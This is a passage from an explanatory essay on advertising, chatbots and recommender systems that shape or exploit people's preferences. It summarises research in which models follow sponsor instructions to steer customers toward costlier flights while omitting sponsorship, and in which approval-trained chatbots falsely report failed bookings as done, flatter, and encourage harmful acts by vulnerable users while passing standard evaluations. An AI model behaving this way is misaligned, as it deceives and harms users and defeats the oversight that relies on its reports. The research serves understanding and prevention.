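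Tang and colleagues found something similar in more ordinary conversations. They built an imitation of ChatGPT that inferred users' interests and personality from what they typed and mentioned products from a list when they were relevant to the topic. A meal plan, for example, might include a particular brand. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality and gave them half an hour of tasks such as writing a story or a cover letter. Some people saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

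In conversations with advertisements, the chatbot mentioned a promoted product nearly eight times on average. In each group shown advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and almost nobody clicked on it. People who wanted to learn about the advertisements or remove them were more likely to ask the chatbot than to click the link.

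The ratings matter more for a system that learns from stated preferences. Users of GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible, helpful, convincing and relevant than any other group, including the groups that saw no advertisements. Each group had only about thirty people, so the order may be partly due to chance. But a developer who relied on these ratings would have no reason to think that the advertisements were doing any harm. When Tang and colleagues later raised the subject of advertising, participants, who now knew that such conversations contained advertisements, called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

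Despite users' enthusiasm for the answers with advertisements, a language model graded such answers lower. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o score a smaller model's answers to 80 standard tasks, and the version that inserted advertisements got lower marks in every category. The users had worked on different tasks, so this does not prove that they were mistaken, but it suggests that their ratings may not reflect a loss of quality that a different kind of judge would record.

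The study did not test whether the advertisements led to purchases. Only seven people clicked on any link in the chatbot's answers, though 27 asked it follow-up questions about a promoted product, such as whether it was affordable.

### Whether the readers lost anything

Steering people towards a sponsored book does not necessarily make them worse off. Salvi and colleagues measured how much participants valued their books by offering each a choice between the book and $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then explained the experiment, told everyone which books it had promoted and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 in the chat placement group and about 5 in each of the three persuasion groups.

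On one reading, the persuasion did no harm. If the chatbots had pushed people into taking books they did not want, those people should have been quick to take the money, but they were not. They were also about as confident as the search group that the book suited them, and as likely to say they would read it within a month. Even after the debriefing, between 32% and 34% of the people in the persuasion groups kept their books, compared with 32% in the search group. Every book came from a list of readers' favourites and closely matched the request. A chatbot that talks someone into one of these books is perhaps no worse than an enthusiastic bookseller, and the reader might well end up happier than if they had struggled to choose between five blurbs.

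But persuasion may also have changed the measure of value. A reader made the first choice just after a chatbot had told her that the book was perfect for someone with her tastes. If that raised the amount she would pay for it, her decision to keep the book shows that the persuasion worked, but not whether the book was worth more to her than the one she would otherwise have chosen. The payment question in the Facebook experiment has the same weakness, because it also measures people's preferences after they have been influenced.

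The test is also coarse, because the share of people who keep their books could stay the same while many of them end up with a book they like less. Suppose a reader values one thriller at $1.80 and the sponsored thriller at $1.20. A chatbot that persuades her to take the sponsored one leaves her 60 cents worse off, a third of what she stood to gain, but she still prefers the book to $1, so the experiment does not detect the loss. Someone who values both thrillers at less than $1 takes the money in either case. Nearly two-thirds of the participants preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2.

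How much readers lose depends on how well they could have chosen alone. A reader who knows which of the five books she would enjoy most loses whenever the chatbot talks her out of it, but one who can't tell from a short description which she would prefer loses nothing on average, because a book picked at random is as good for her as one she would have chosen herself.

The second offer may not fully solve the problem, even though people then knew about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues stress that most of those who had kept their books did so again. In the open persuasion group, however, 26 of about 152 changed their minds and took the money, roughly one in six, compared with one in thirteen in the search group. A few in each group switched the other way.

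These later choices don't reliably show what readers preferred before the chatbot influenced them. The debriefing told people that the chatbot had promoted a book, but they could still remember its description and weren't shown a better alternative. This would make the fall in the share who kept their books too small. But people who learn they were manipulated may reject a book out of annoyance, even if they would have enjoyed it, which would make the fall too large. There is some evidence of annoyance in the chat placement group. Its chatbot described every book neutrally and barely changed what people chose, but the share who kept their books still fell by 3.2 points. The difference between that and the 5.2-point fall in the open persuasion group could easily be due to chance.

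More people in the persuasion groups also had a sponsored book to reconsider. Assuming that only people with a sponsored book changed their minds, the net fall was about 5 in every 100 of them after search and about 9 in every 100 after open persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust in a chatbot may be unusually fragile once people learn of a commercial motive, but the two falls look less different after this adjustment, and the figure for search is uncertain.

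To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need to know how much people valued the books before the conversation, or how much they enjoyed them later. They could ask readers to price all five books from the publishers' descriptions, let the chatbot persuade half of the readers, and ask everyone to price the books again after reading. Salvi and colleagues have no data on enjoyment because logistical problems after the experiment led them to pay participants the price of their chosen book instead of sending it.

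Whichever reading is correct, the choices are a poor guide to the books' quality. In the open persuasion group, 61.2% of people chose a book from the sponsored fifth and 38.8% chose one from the other four-fifths. Each sponsored book shown was about six times as likely to be chosen as each unsponsored one, although the two sets were equally good on average. A recommender that learned from these records would rate the sponsored books far above the rest, even if no reader had lost any money.

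The experiment was a mild test of possible harm, since there were few bad books to promote. In Schnadower Mustri and colleagues' study of targeted advertisements, the advertisers tended to be lower-quality sellers with higher prices. A chatbot that sold financial products or medicines could do more damage with the same techniques. A single session also cannot show whether people become wary of a chatbot that keeps recommending sponsored products or come to trust it more. Real advertisers could choose which readers to approach, which might make the persuasion stronger but might also match people with books they like.

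### When the sponsor influences the assistant

An advertiser can also influence the assistant that acts on a customer's preferences, without changing the preferences themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily 23 language models would follow instructions to favour advertisers. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions such as "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A simulated customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the assistant had to suggest one of two similar flights. The sponsored one cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699.

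All but five of the models suggested the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The price difference averages about $750, so a customer who always followed the advice would overpay by about $620 per trip with Grok and $210 with Claude. This loss is clearer than any in the book experiment, because the flights were similar and everyone would rather pay less for the same journey.

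The assistants' suggestions also depended on who was asking. Wu and colleagues described some customers as, say, a neurosurgeon or a senior attorney with a concert to attend, and others as a warehouse worker or a single parent with a family emergency. On average, the models suggested the more expensive flight to 64% of the first group and 49% of the second. This gap tended to widen when the models reasoned before answering, mainly because they became more likely to suggest the more expensive flight to well-off customers.

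In a further test, the researchers told the assistant how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They then modelled the probability that it would suggest the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁),

where *c*₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*₀ the price of the other, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A high α means that the model tends to suggest sponsored flights whatever the circumstances. A high β means that it holds back when the extra cost is a large share of the customer's wealth, and a high γ means that it responds to the website's commission.

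Most models had a high α, and most were sensitive to the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, though some suggested the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly have made a difference. A model with a high β gives a $750 loss much more weight for a customer with $1,000 than for one with $200,000, since it is 75% of the first customer's money and less than 0.4% of the second's. Many economists would agree that the poorer customer suffers more from the loss, but this does not justify making the richer one pay it, because she gets nothing in return. Consumer surplus, which counts every dollar equally, would fall by $750 in either case.

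The assistant had to name a single flight, so it could not describe both and let the customer decide. Wu and colleagues relaxed this requirement in a second experiment, in which the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Every model mentioned the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Mentioning a second flight is not necessarily a disservice, but the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

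The researchers found no false statements about either flight, and when the models misled customers, they did so through emphasis and omission. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time, although the researchers had assigned sponsors at random and an impartial adviser would have preferred it at most half the time. When models brought up the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and the price in 21%. The models that omitted the price most often were mostly older or weaker ones. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably and always gave its price, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. The models had been neither asked to disclose sponsorship nor forbidden to do so. Wu and colleagues think some of these omissions could break American rules against deceptive advertising.

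Two more tests dealt with products the customer did not need or should probably avoid. In the first, simulated users asked for help with a maths problem. Every model solved it, but several also recommended a sponsored tutoring service, including Gemini 3 Pro in 39% of its answers. In the second, the users were short of money for rent, car repairs or a brother's insulin. The researchers had told the models to promote two payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, whenever this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so the instruction allowed models to refuse.

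When Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the same Claude model to promote certain books, it was at least as persuasive as the other models, so the earlier result does not show that Claude protects its users in general. It seems to resist a vague suggestion that would plainly hurt the customer, but to follow a direct instruction to promote a harmless product.

Website owners also could not rely on a simple instruction to put customers first. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interests, many suggested the cheaper flight more often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly suggested it less often, and they often chose the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The variation between the 23 models tested suggests that each model needs its own test.

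A company that means to sell only a place on a chatbot's list may end up selling persuasion as well. In the book experiment, the chatbots gave neutral descriptions when Salvi and colleagues did not instruct them to persuade. But in the flight experiment, some of the models that Wu and colleagues tested talked up the sponsored flight when the website had asked for little more than priority in the display.

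### Advertising to shopping agents

Some assistants can complete a purchase. A shopper who asks one to buy "a quiet espresso machine under $200" may never see a product page, so an advertiser has to influence which product the assistant chooses.

An advertiser who reaches only the shopper's agent exerts a different kind of influence from the ones Galbraith and Hayek argued about. In the earlier notation, the shopper ranks machines by *v(b(x))*, where *b* stands for her beliefs about each machine and *v* for her values. The advertiser changes neither, but tries to change the agent's estimates of which machines are quiet and how much she cares about noise. Her preferences are therefore the same before and after the influence, and the Pareto test works again. If the agent buys a louder machine at a higher price, the shopper is worse off by the only ranking she has.

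When an agent buys the machine for a shopper, however, the purchase record no longer contains a revealed preference. An order she placed herself would at least be evidence of what she wanted at that moment, but this one shows what the agent selected. A system that learns from such orders learns partly from the choices of other software. The first real evidence of her preferences may be whether she returns the machine, but many people will keep a mediocre one because returning it is a nuisance or because they never learn that a better one was available.

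"Sponsored" labels also work differently when software reads them. They let a shopper discount what the seller tells her. An agent might do the same, ignore the label, or take it as a reason to trust the product. In the labelled group of the book experiment, some chatbots told readers that a book's sponsorship was a sign of its quality. Those chatbots had instructions to persuade, so an agent without such instructions may well read a label more sceptically. In the flight experiment, the assistants had information about which airlines were sponsors but usually did not pass it on, so a customer may never learn about a label that her assistant has read.

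Sellers may also find agents easier to study than people. A shop can send the same agent to its own website a thousand times, changing a few words in the product description each time, and see which version leads to a sale. Wording that works on one customer's agent may then work on the agent of every customer who uses the same model. Human shoppers vary much more, which is one reason retailers struggle to measure whether their advertisements work. But an agent can also read every specification and compare a hundred prices without getting tired, so sellers who depend on customers not shopping around could lose business. The net effect will depend on how well agents resist wording that gives no information about the product.

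### How an assistant's questions shape the answers

An assistant usually asks what the customer wants before it recommends anything. Her answers are stated preferences, and the assistant can influence them through its choice of questions.

Suppose two espresso machines cost $150 each. One is quiet but has no milk frother, and the other is noisy but has one. A shopper with thin walls would pay $60 extra for quiet and $25 extra for a frother, so the quiet machine is worth $35 more to her. A neutral assistant would ask about both features and recommend the quiet machine. An assistant that favours the seller of the noisy machine asks only whether she likes cappuccino. She says truthfully that she does, and the assistant records a preference for frothers and nothing about noise. By that record, the noisy machine is worth $25 more. The assistant then recommends it as the best match for what she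 asked for, without having said anything false.

This might happen in two ways, which call for different responses. If the shopper still cares about quiet but nobody asked about it, only the record of her preferences is wrong, and a few more questions would correct it. But people often arrive unsure how much each feature matters to them, and work it out as they talk. If five minutes of questions about cappuccino lead her to think of herself as someone who needs a frother, the questions have changed what she wants, and a longer questionnaire would just record the new preference.

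An analyst could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to different sets of questions and later asking everyone to rank the same complete list of features. If the groups' rankings match, the questions changed only the record of people's preferences. If people still favour whichever feature the assistant asked about, the questions changed the preferences themselves, at least for a while. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the chatbots' questions, so we cannot tell from their results how strong either effect is. They did find that tying a sponsored book to tastes the reader had already expressed was one of the tactics that predicted success. A seller could use people's answers in this way, and an assistant that chooses the questions has some control over which tastes people express.

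Selective questioning would also be hard to detect in a transcript. An auditor can check a claim about a machine's noise level against the manufacturer's specifications, but to catch an assistant that never mentions noise, she has to think of the missing question and have independent reason to believe the answer would have mattered to that customer.

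## How an optimising system responds to influenced preferences

An assistant that records one shopper's preferences badly may sell her the wrong product. Other systems combine the preferences of thousands of people into a single decision, so an advertiser who influences some of those people can change what the rest receive. A system that serves the same people many times may score higher by changing what they like.

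### When one decision serves everybody

Suppose an office of 1,000 people uses software to choose one coffee for everyone. The software asks each person to rate two coffees, A and B, and orders the one with the higher mean rating. Each person values A at 6 and B at 5, but anyone who sees an advertisement for B rates B 2 points higher than they otherwise would.

If the advertiser reaches 600 people, B's mean is (600 × 7 + 400 × 5)/1,000 = 6.2, and the system gives everyone B. By pre-influence values, each person loses 1, for a total of 1,000. If people had chosen for themselves, only the 600 who saw the advertisement would have taken B, and the loss would have been 600. The other 400 preferred A before the campaign and still prefer it, so they are worse off by both their earlier and their current preferences.

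If the advertiser reaches 400 people, B's mean is only 5.8 and everybody gets A. Nobody loses anything by pre-influence values, whereas the 400 would have lost 1 each if they had chosen for themselves. Aggregation therefore prevents the advertising from changing what anyone gets in this case, while in the first case it extends the effect to people the advertiser didn't reach.

The system responds the same way to true information. Suppose B really was worth 7 to everybody and the advertisement explained why. If it reached 600 people, all 1,000 would get the better coffee, including the 400 who never heard the explanation. If it reached only 400, everyone would be left with the worse coffee.

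If A leads by *g* per person and the advertisement adds *d* for each person it reaches, the advertiser must reach more than a share *g/d* of the people to change the outcome, here one half. An advertisement that added 10 would need to reach slightly more than 100 people, so a small group of enthusiasts could decide for the whole office. A majority vote would prevent this, because it counts each person once, however strongly they feel. But under a majority vote, the advertisement would only have to add slightly more than 1 for each person it reached.

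### What persuasion earns under different rules

Say the seller of B earns $4 for each person who gets its coffee and pays $5 to reach each person. If people choose for themselves, the seller loses $1 on each person it reaches, so it does not advertise. If the software picks the coffee with the higher mean, reaching 501 people costs $2,505 and brings in all 1,000 sales, worth $4,000, so advertising becomes profitable. Reaching 500 people or fewer earns the seller nothing, so the rule also favours large advertisers. A seller with $2,000 to spend can reach only 400 people and makes no sales.

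Advertisers would have different incentives under other rules. For example, the software could serve B to a random share of people equal to the share who prefer it. Each person persuaded would then add one sale, as with individual choice, but the person who gets B may not be the one who saw the advertisement. If 400 people were persuaded, about 240 of the 400 who got B would never have seen the advertisement.

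Recommenders often treat people with similar histories alike, which is between choosing for each person and choosing for everybody. If the software sorts the office into two groups of 500 and picks one coffee for each group, an advertiser that can reach 400 people should concentrate on one group, because that group's mean for B then rises to 6.6 and all 500 members get B. If the advertiser divided its effort equally, neither group would get B.

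| How the system decides | People who get B if 400 see the advertisement | People who get B if 600 see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person chooses** | 400 | 600 |
| **Higher mean, one coffee for all** | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Random share equal to the share who prefer B** | 400 | 600 |
| **Higher mean in each of two groups, with targeted advertising** | 500 | 1,000 |

Each person who gets B loses 1 by pre-influence values, so the figures in the table are also the total losses.

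After B's campaign has reached 600 people, the seller of A needs to reach only 101 with an equally effective advertisement to retake the lead and win back the whole office. When a slight lead wins the entire market, both sellers have a reason to keep spending, and the one that stops first loses all its customers. This contest is harsher than the one between the two roasters who would both have preferred a ban, because neither roaster's campaign could take all of its rival's customers.

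A temporary campaign can also have a lasting effect. Suppose people forget B's advertisement within a month, but by then they have got used to drinking B and value it 2 points more. B's mean is now 7, and the software keeps ordering it without further advertising. The software has changed people's preferences, though nobody designed it to and it did not calculate the future effects of its orders.

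### A model of preferences that change

A system that looks ahead may change preferences because doing so raises its score. Engineers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states *S* (the situations the system can be in) and a set of actions *A*. A transition function *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function *R* scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function never changes, so a song that scores 6 on the first day scores 6 in the same situation a year later.

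Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove this assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person might be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. There is now a separate reward function *R*_θ for each of these states, so she can score the same event differently after she has changed. The transition function becomes

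T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

which gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together. An action *a*ₜ can therefore change the world, the person or both.

The definition does not specify which cognitive state to use when scoring each step. One option, the real-time reward, sums *R* using θₜ, the person's cognitive state at each moment. Another, the initial reward, uses θ₀, her cognitive state at the start, throughout. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. They compare eight ways of scoring such problems and find faults in all of them.

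They also define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. A system influences someone if, compared with that policy, it changes the probabilities of how her cognitive states will develop. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Whether this incentive exists depends on the objective and on how people change, so it can exist even if no designer intended it.

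Recommenders that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise total reward) are closest to the real-time option. Their reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, and whether a user clicks depends on her preferences at that moment.

### When changing a preference pays

For example, a video service might offer a user cookery lessons, which she rates 6 a round, or product reviews, which she rates 4. If the service shows her promotional clips for one round, she rates that round −1 but rates reviews 9 from then on. Over *H* rounds, lessons alone score 6*H*. One round of promotional clips followed by reviews scores −1 + 9(*H* − 1), or 9*H* − 10, which is higher when *H* is at least 4.

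| Horizon | Lessons only | Persuade, then reviews | The same, by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 rounds | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 rounds | 18 | 17 | 7 |
| 4 rounds | 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 rounds | 30 | 35 | 15 |

Over five rounds, the service scores 35 by persuading her and 30 by giving her the lessons she wanted. By her original preferences, persuading her is worth only 15. More accurate ratings would not correct this, because she gave every rating honestly, based on what she thought at the time.

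Persuasion lowers the score by 7 points in the first round, because the service scores −1 instead of 6, but raises it by 3 points in every later round. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average score per round after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always involves changing the person.

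In one example, a man called Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, becomes a believer, and scores each later exposure at +100. Over three or more rounds, a system earns the highest real-time reward by converting him.

But the numbers do not show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can look desirable in another story with the same numbers. If the promotional clips were a dull first piano lesson and the reviews were playing the piano, the same policy would describe a good teacher. Hayek's example of schools that teach children to love literature has the same structure.

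A longer horizon lets a system carry out kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives it more time to make up for initial losses, as the table shows. But it can also discourage influence by including later losses that a shorter horizon leaves out. Suppose a misleading headline gets a 7 instead of a 6 but halves every later rating because the user stops trusting the service. A system that maximises ratings over one round uses the headline, but one that maximises their total over two rounds does not, because 7 + 3.5 is less than 6 + 6. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait of this kind.

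An advertiser can make persuasion worthwhile over fewer rounds. If a seller gives the video service a bonus worth 1.5 points for each round of product reviews, reviews still score lower than lessons for a user whose tastes haven't changed, at 5.5 against 6. But persuading her now gives a higher total than lessons from three rounds instead of four, because −1 + 10.5 + 10.5 = 20, while three rounds of lessons give 18. The seller has paid only for placement, but the bonus also gives the service a stronger reason to change the user's tastes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a shop's recommender could learn to shift customers' preferences towards higher sales, at the customers' expense, without anyone intending it to.

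### Simulated recommenders

Researchers first used artificial users to test whether learning programs would find such policies. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) had a program make 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Drawing loosely on research into social media, they added a rule that articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

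The program had access only to its past recommendations and the clicks they received. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, for the second quarter, and left-wing articles for the rest. If a strong-left user reached the 75% limit halfway through, the last 15 recommendations would get about 11 clicks, almost as many as the 12 expected from showing an unchanged user 30 left-wing articles. The program did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist, whom the rule did not affect, what he already liked. It used the same strategies on four new users whose tastes differed from those of any user it had trained on.

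A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as much engagement as the trained program. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their program ended up polarising people each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that a designer could have prevented the behaviour without losing much engagement.

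Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a reinforcement-learning recommender with one that optimised only for the next choice. In their user model, which they took from economics, simulated users tended to drift towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

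The reinforcement-learning recommender moved most users to a single region. Judged by users' current preferences, its average total engagement was 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted recommender. Judged by their initial preferences, it was −0.08 against 1.99. As in the video example, the system's score rose while the value to the original person fell. The reinforcement-learning recommender also did worse when judged by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

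The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Its objective did not reward changing their preferences, because later rounds did not count, but the items it chose to satisfy users in the current round still affected what they liked next. A system can therefore shift preferences without any incentive to do so, as the office software did.

### Language models trained on approval

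Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in chatbots rather than recommenders in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the simulated situations, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of further training.

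The chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their flight when the booking tool had failed, because users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the failure. When users asked about politics, it agreed with them more strongly, however extreme their views. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft when those users rated encouragement highly.

These tests differ from the video example. The traveller who believes she has a ticket still wants to go to New York, so the chatbot has changed her beliefs and the record, but not her values. In the drug case, the chatbot approves of a desire the user already had. The closest match is a test in which users were undecided about whether to do something harmful, such as try cigarettes. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, more users went ahead, and they gave better ratings because the researchers had specified that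 they would enjoy it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

The most useful finding comes from a version in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An average over all users could therefore look reassuring even if the system seriously harmed a few, just as a small average effect of advertising can hide a large effect on first-time buyers.

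When Williams and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering, the models almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and an auditor who relied on it could mistake a system that exploits approval for one that serves welfare.

The 2024 experiments provide less evidence about long horizons. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten did not make the behaviour significantly worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result, but they have not shown this.

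### What happened with real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that Meta researchers ran on users of the company's chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot to be helpful and safe. One of these also gave a small weight to predicted hearts, and another gave them a larger weight. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

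Hearts became 9.7% more common with the small weight and 28% more common with the larger one. They are rare, so the larger increase means roughly 1,280 hearts in a million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is much less certain, since its confidence interval runs from about 7 extra hearts per million to about 187. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

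The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the larger weight, it said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7% originally. People tend to give a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had given no sign of leaving. Its helpfulness score, which came from a separate model of expert judgements, fell by 16%.

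This is strong evidence that training on real approval changes what a chatbot does, and that the change can raise approval at the expense of the service. People may have liked warm replies all along, so it doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences. Each reward applied to a single reply, so the premature goodbyes resemble the misleading headline, which gets a reaction now but may do harm later.

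Hearts carry some information about whether people value the service. Han and colleagues found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people gave those hearts before anyone had trained the chatbot to attract them. Once a chatbot learns to get hearts by saying "bye", they are no longer linked to whatever made people come back.

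More recent evidence from ordinary conversations is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly meaning that the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For every type of disempowerment studied, users who rated these conversations gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all conversations. A developer who trained on those ratings could therefore reward the behaviour. However, this is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, and the comparison did not involve training a chatbot on the ratings. The ratings also measure short-term satisfaction, before users have had much time to regret taking the advice.

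### The case for doubting the simulations

A fair objection is that the researchers built the results into the simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that made users polarise. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their 2022 set-up so that a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have this property. Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward harmful advice. These experiments show that a learning system can find and use an existing weakness, but they cannot show how many people have that weakness or how strong it is.

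The video example depends on such assumptions too. If persuasion raised the user's rating of reviews from 4 to 5, it would never beat showing her lessons, because she would still like lessons more. If it raised the rating to 6.5, it would beat lessons only over sixteen rounds or more. If it raised the rating to 9 but wore off after two rounds, each cycle of persuasion and reviews would score 17, compared with 18 for the same number of rounds of lessons, so persuasion would not beat lessons over any horizon. If recommenders are no more persuasive than television commercials, whose effects are usually small and often fade, changing users' preferences may do little to raise many recommenders' scores.

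A system must also discover that persuasion works. In the example, promotional clips score −1 and reviews score 4 for someone whose preferences haven't changed, so each looks worse than lessons when tried alone. Only a system that tries them in the right order and keeps track of the later gains will find the higher-scoring combination. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it settles on a policy that is good enough. The retailers Lewis and Rao studied had similar trouble detecting the small effects of their advertising.

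These objections are strongest against the claim that deployed recommenders already plan long campaigns to reshape people's tastes, which none of the experiments with real users shows. They are weaker against the claim that optimisation makes approval a worse guide to welfare, because a chatbot can learn to attract heart reactions, as Meta's did, whether or not its users' preferences change. A platform also has far more data than a single advertiser and can easily try many forms of influence. Carroll and colleagues expect the incentive to influence users to be stronger where influence is easy. The people most open to persuasion may be too few to affect an average, as in the test with 2% of users.

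The lack of evidence from deployed recommenders is hard to interpret, because outsiders usually need the owner's permission to study one. Carroll and colleagues note that owners rarely give it, since the findings could damage their reputation. A company could run a fairly simple test itself. It could give one random group a cheerful version of its chatbot and another a less cheerful one for several months, then switch everyone to the same version and compare how the groups rate identical replies. If the group that had used the cheerful version then rated plain answers lower than the other group did, the chatbot would have changed what its users liked. Meta's published experiment compared reactions only while people were using the different versions, so it could not detect such a change.

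## Which version of a person's preferences should count

Suppose Maya is choosing between two espresso machines that cost $150 each, one plain and one with a milk frother. She would pay up to $190 for the plain machine and up to $160 for the frother model. Before buying, she spends half an hour with a shopping assistant whose owner earns a commission on the frother model. The assistant makes no false claims, but it keeps bringing up dinner parties and what guests expect after a meal. By the end, Maya would pay up to $220 for the frother model and still $190 for the plain one, so she buys the frother model.

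The conversation left her $30 worse off by the preferences she held before it, because she has a surplus of $10 when she could have had $40. By the preferences she held afterwards, she is $30 better off, with a surplus of $70 instead of $40. Each figure is accurate for the preferences she held at the time, so an analyst has to decide which preferences count.

### Preferences before the influence

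If only Maya's earlier preferences count, nobody can make a sale look better by changing what she wants. This fits the common complaint that a salesman talked someone into buying something.

But education changes preferences too. As Hayek told Galbraith, schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. A child who would rather have played outside has lost something, judged by the preferences she had on her first day of school. Condemning the assistant just for changing Maya's preferences would therefore mean condemning good teachers too.

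A system that keeps to a person's earlier preferences can also trap the person in them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot that developers train on the preferences of a patient, Charlie, at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then encourages those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Or suppose that Bob, the man in their conspiracy example, is already a believer when developers record his preferences. The system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it converts him again. Retraining it on newer preferences may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as he believes them.

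This standard does not even guarantee that the system leaves people's preferences alone. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and keeps urging him to continue after he has come to hate it.

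It is also unclear which moment should count as "before". Maya's $160 already reflected years of seeing advertisements and other people's kitchens. An analyst who measures her preferences today can discount only influences that come later, so the standard favours advertisers who reached her earlier.

### Preferences after the influence

The case for counting Maya's later preferences is that she now has to live with the machine. People also often judge better with more experience. If she happily froths milk with it every morning for a year, it would be odd to insist, based on what she thought before she owned it, that she is worse off.

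However, any manipulation that works meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on ratings resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or a missing fact may already have affected their judgement.

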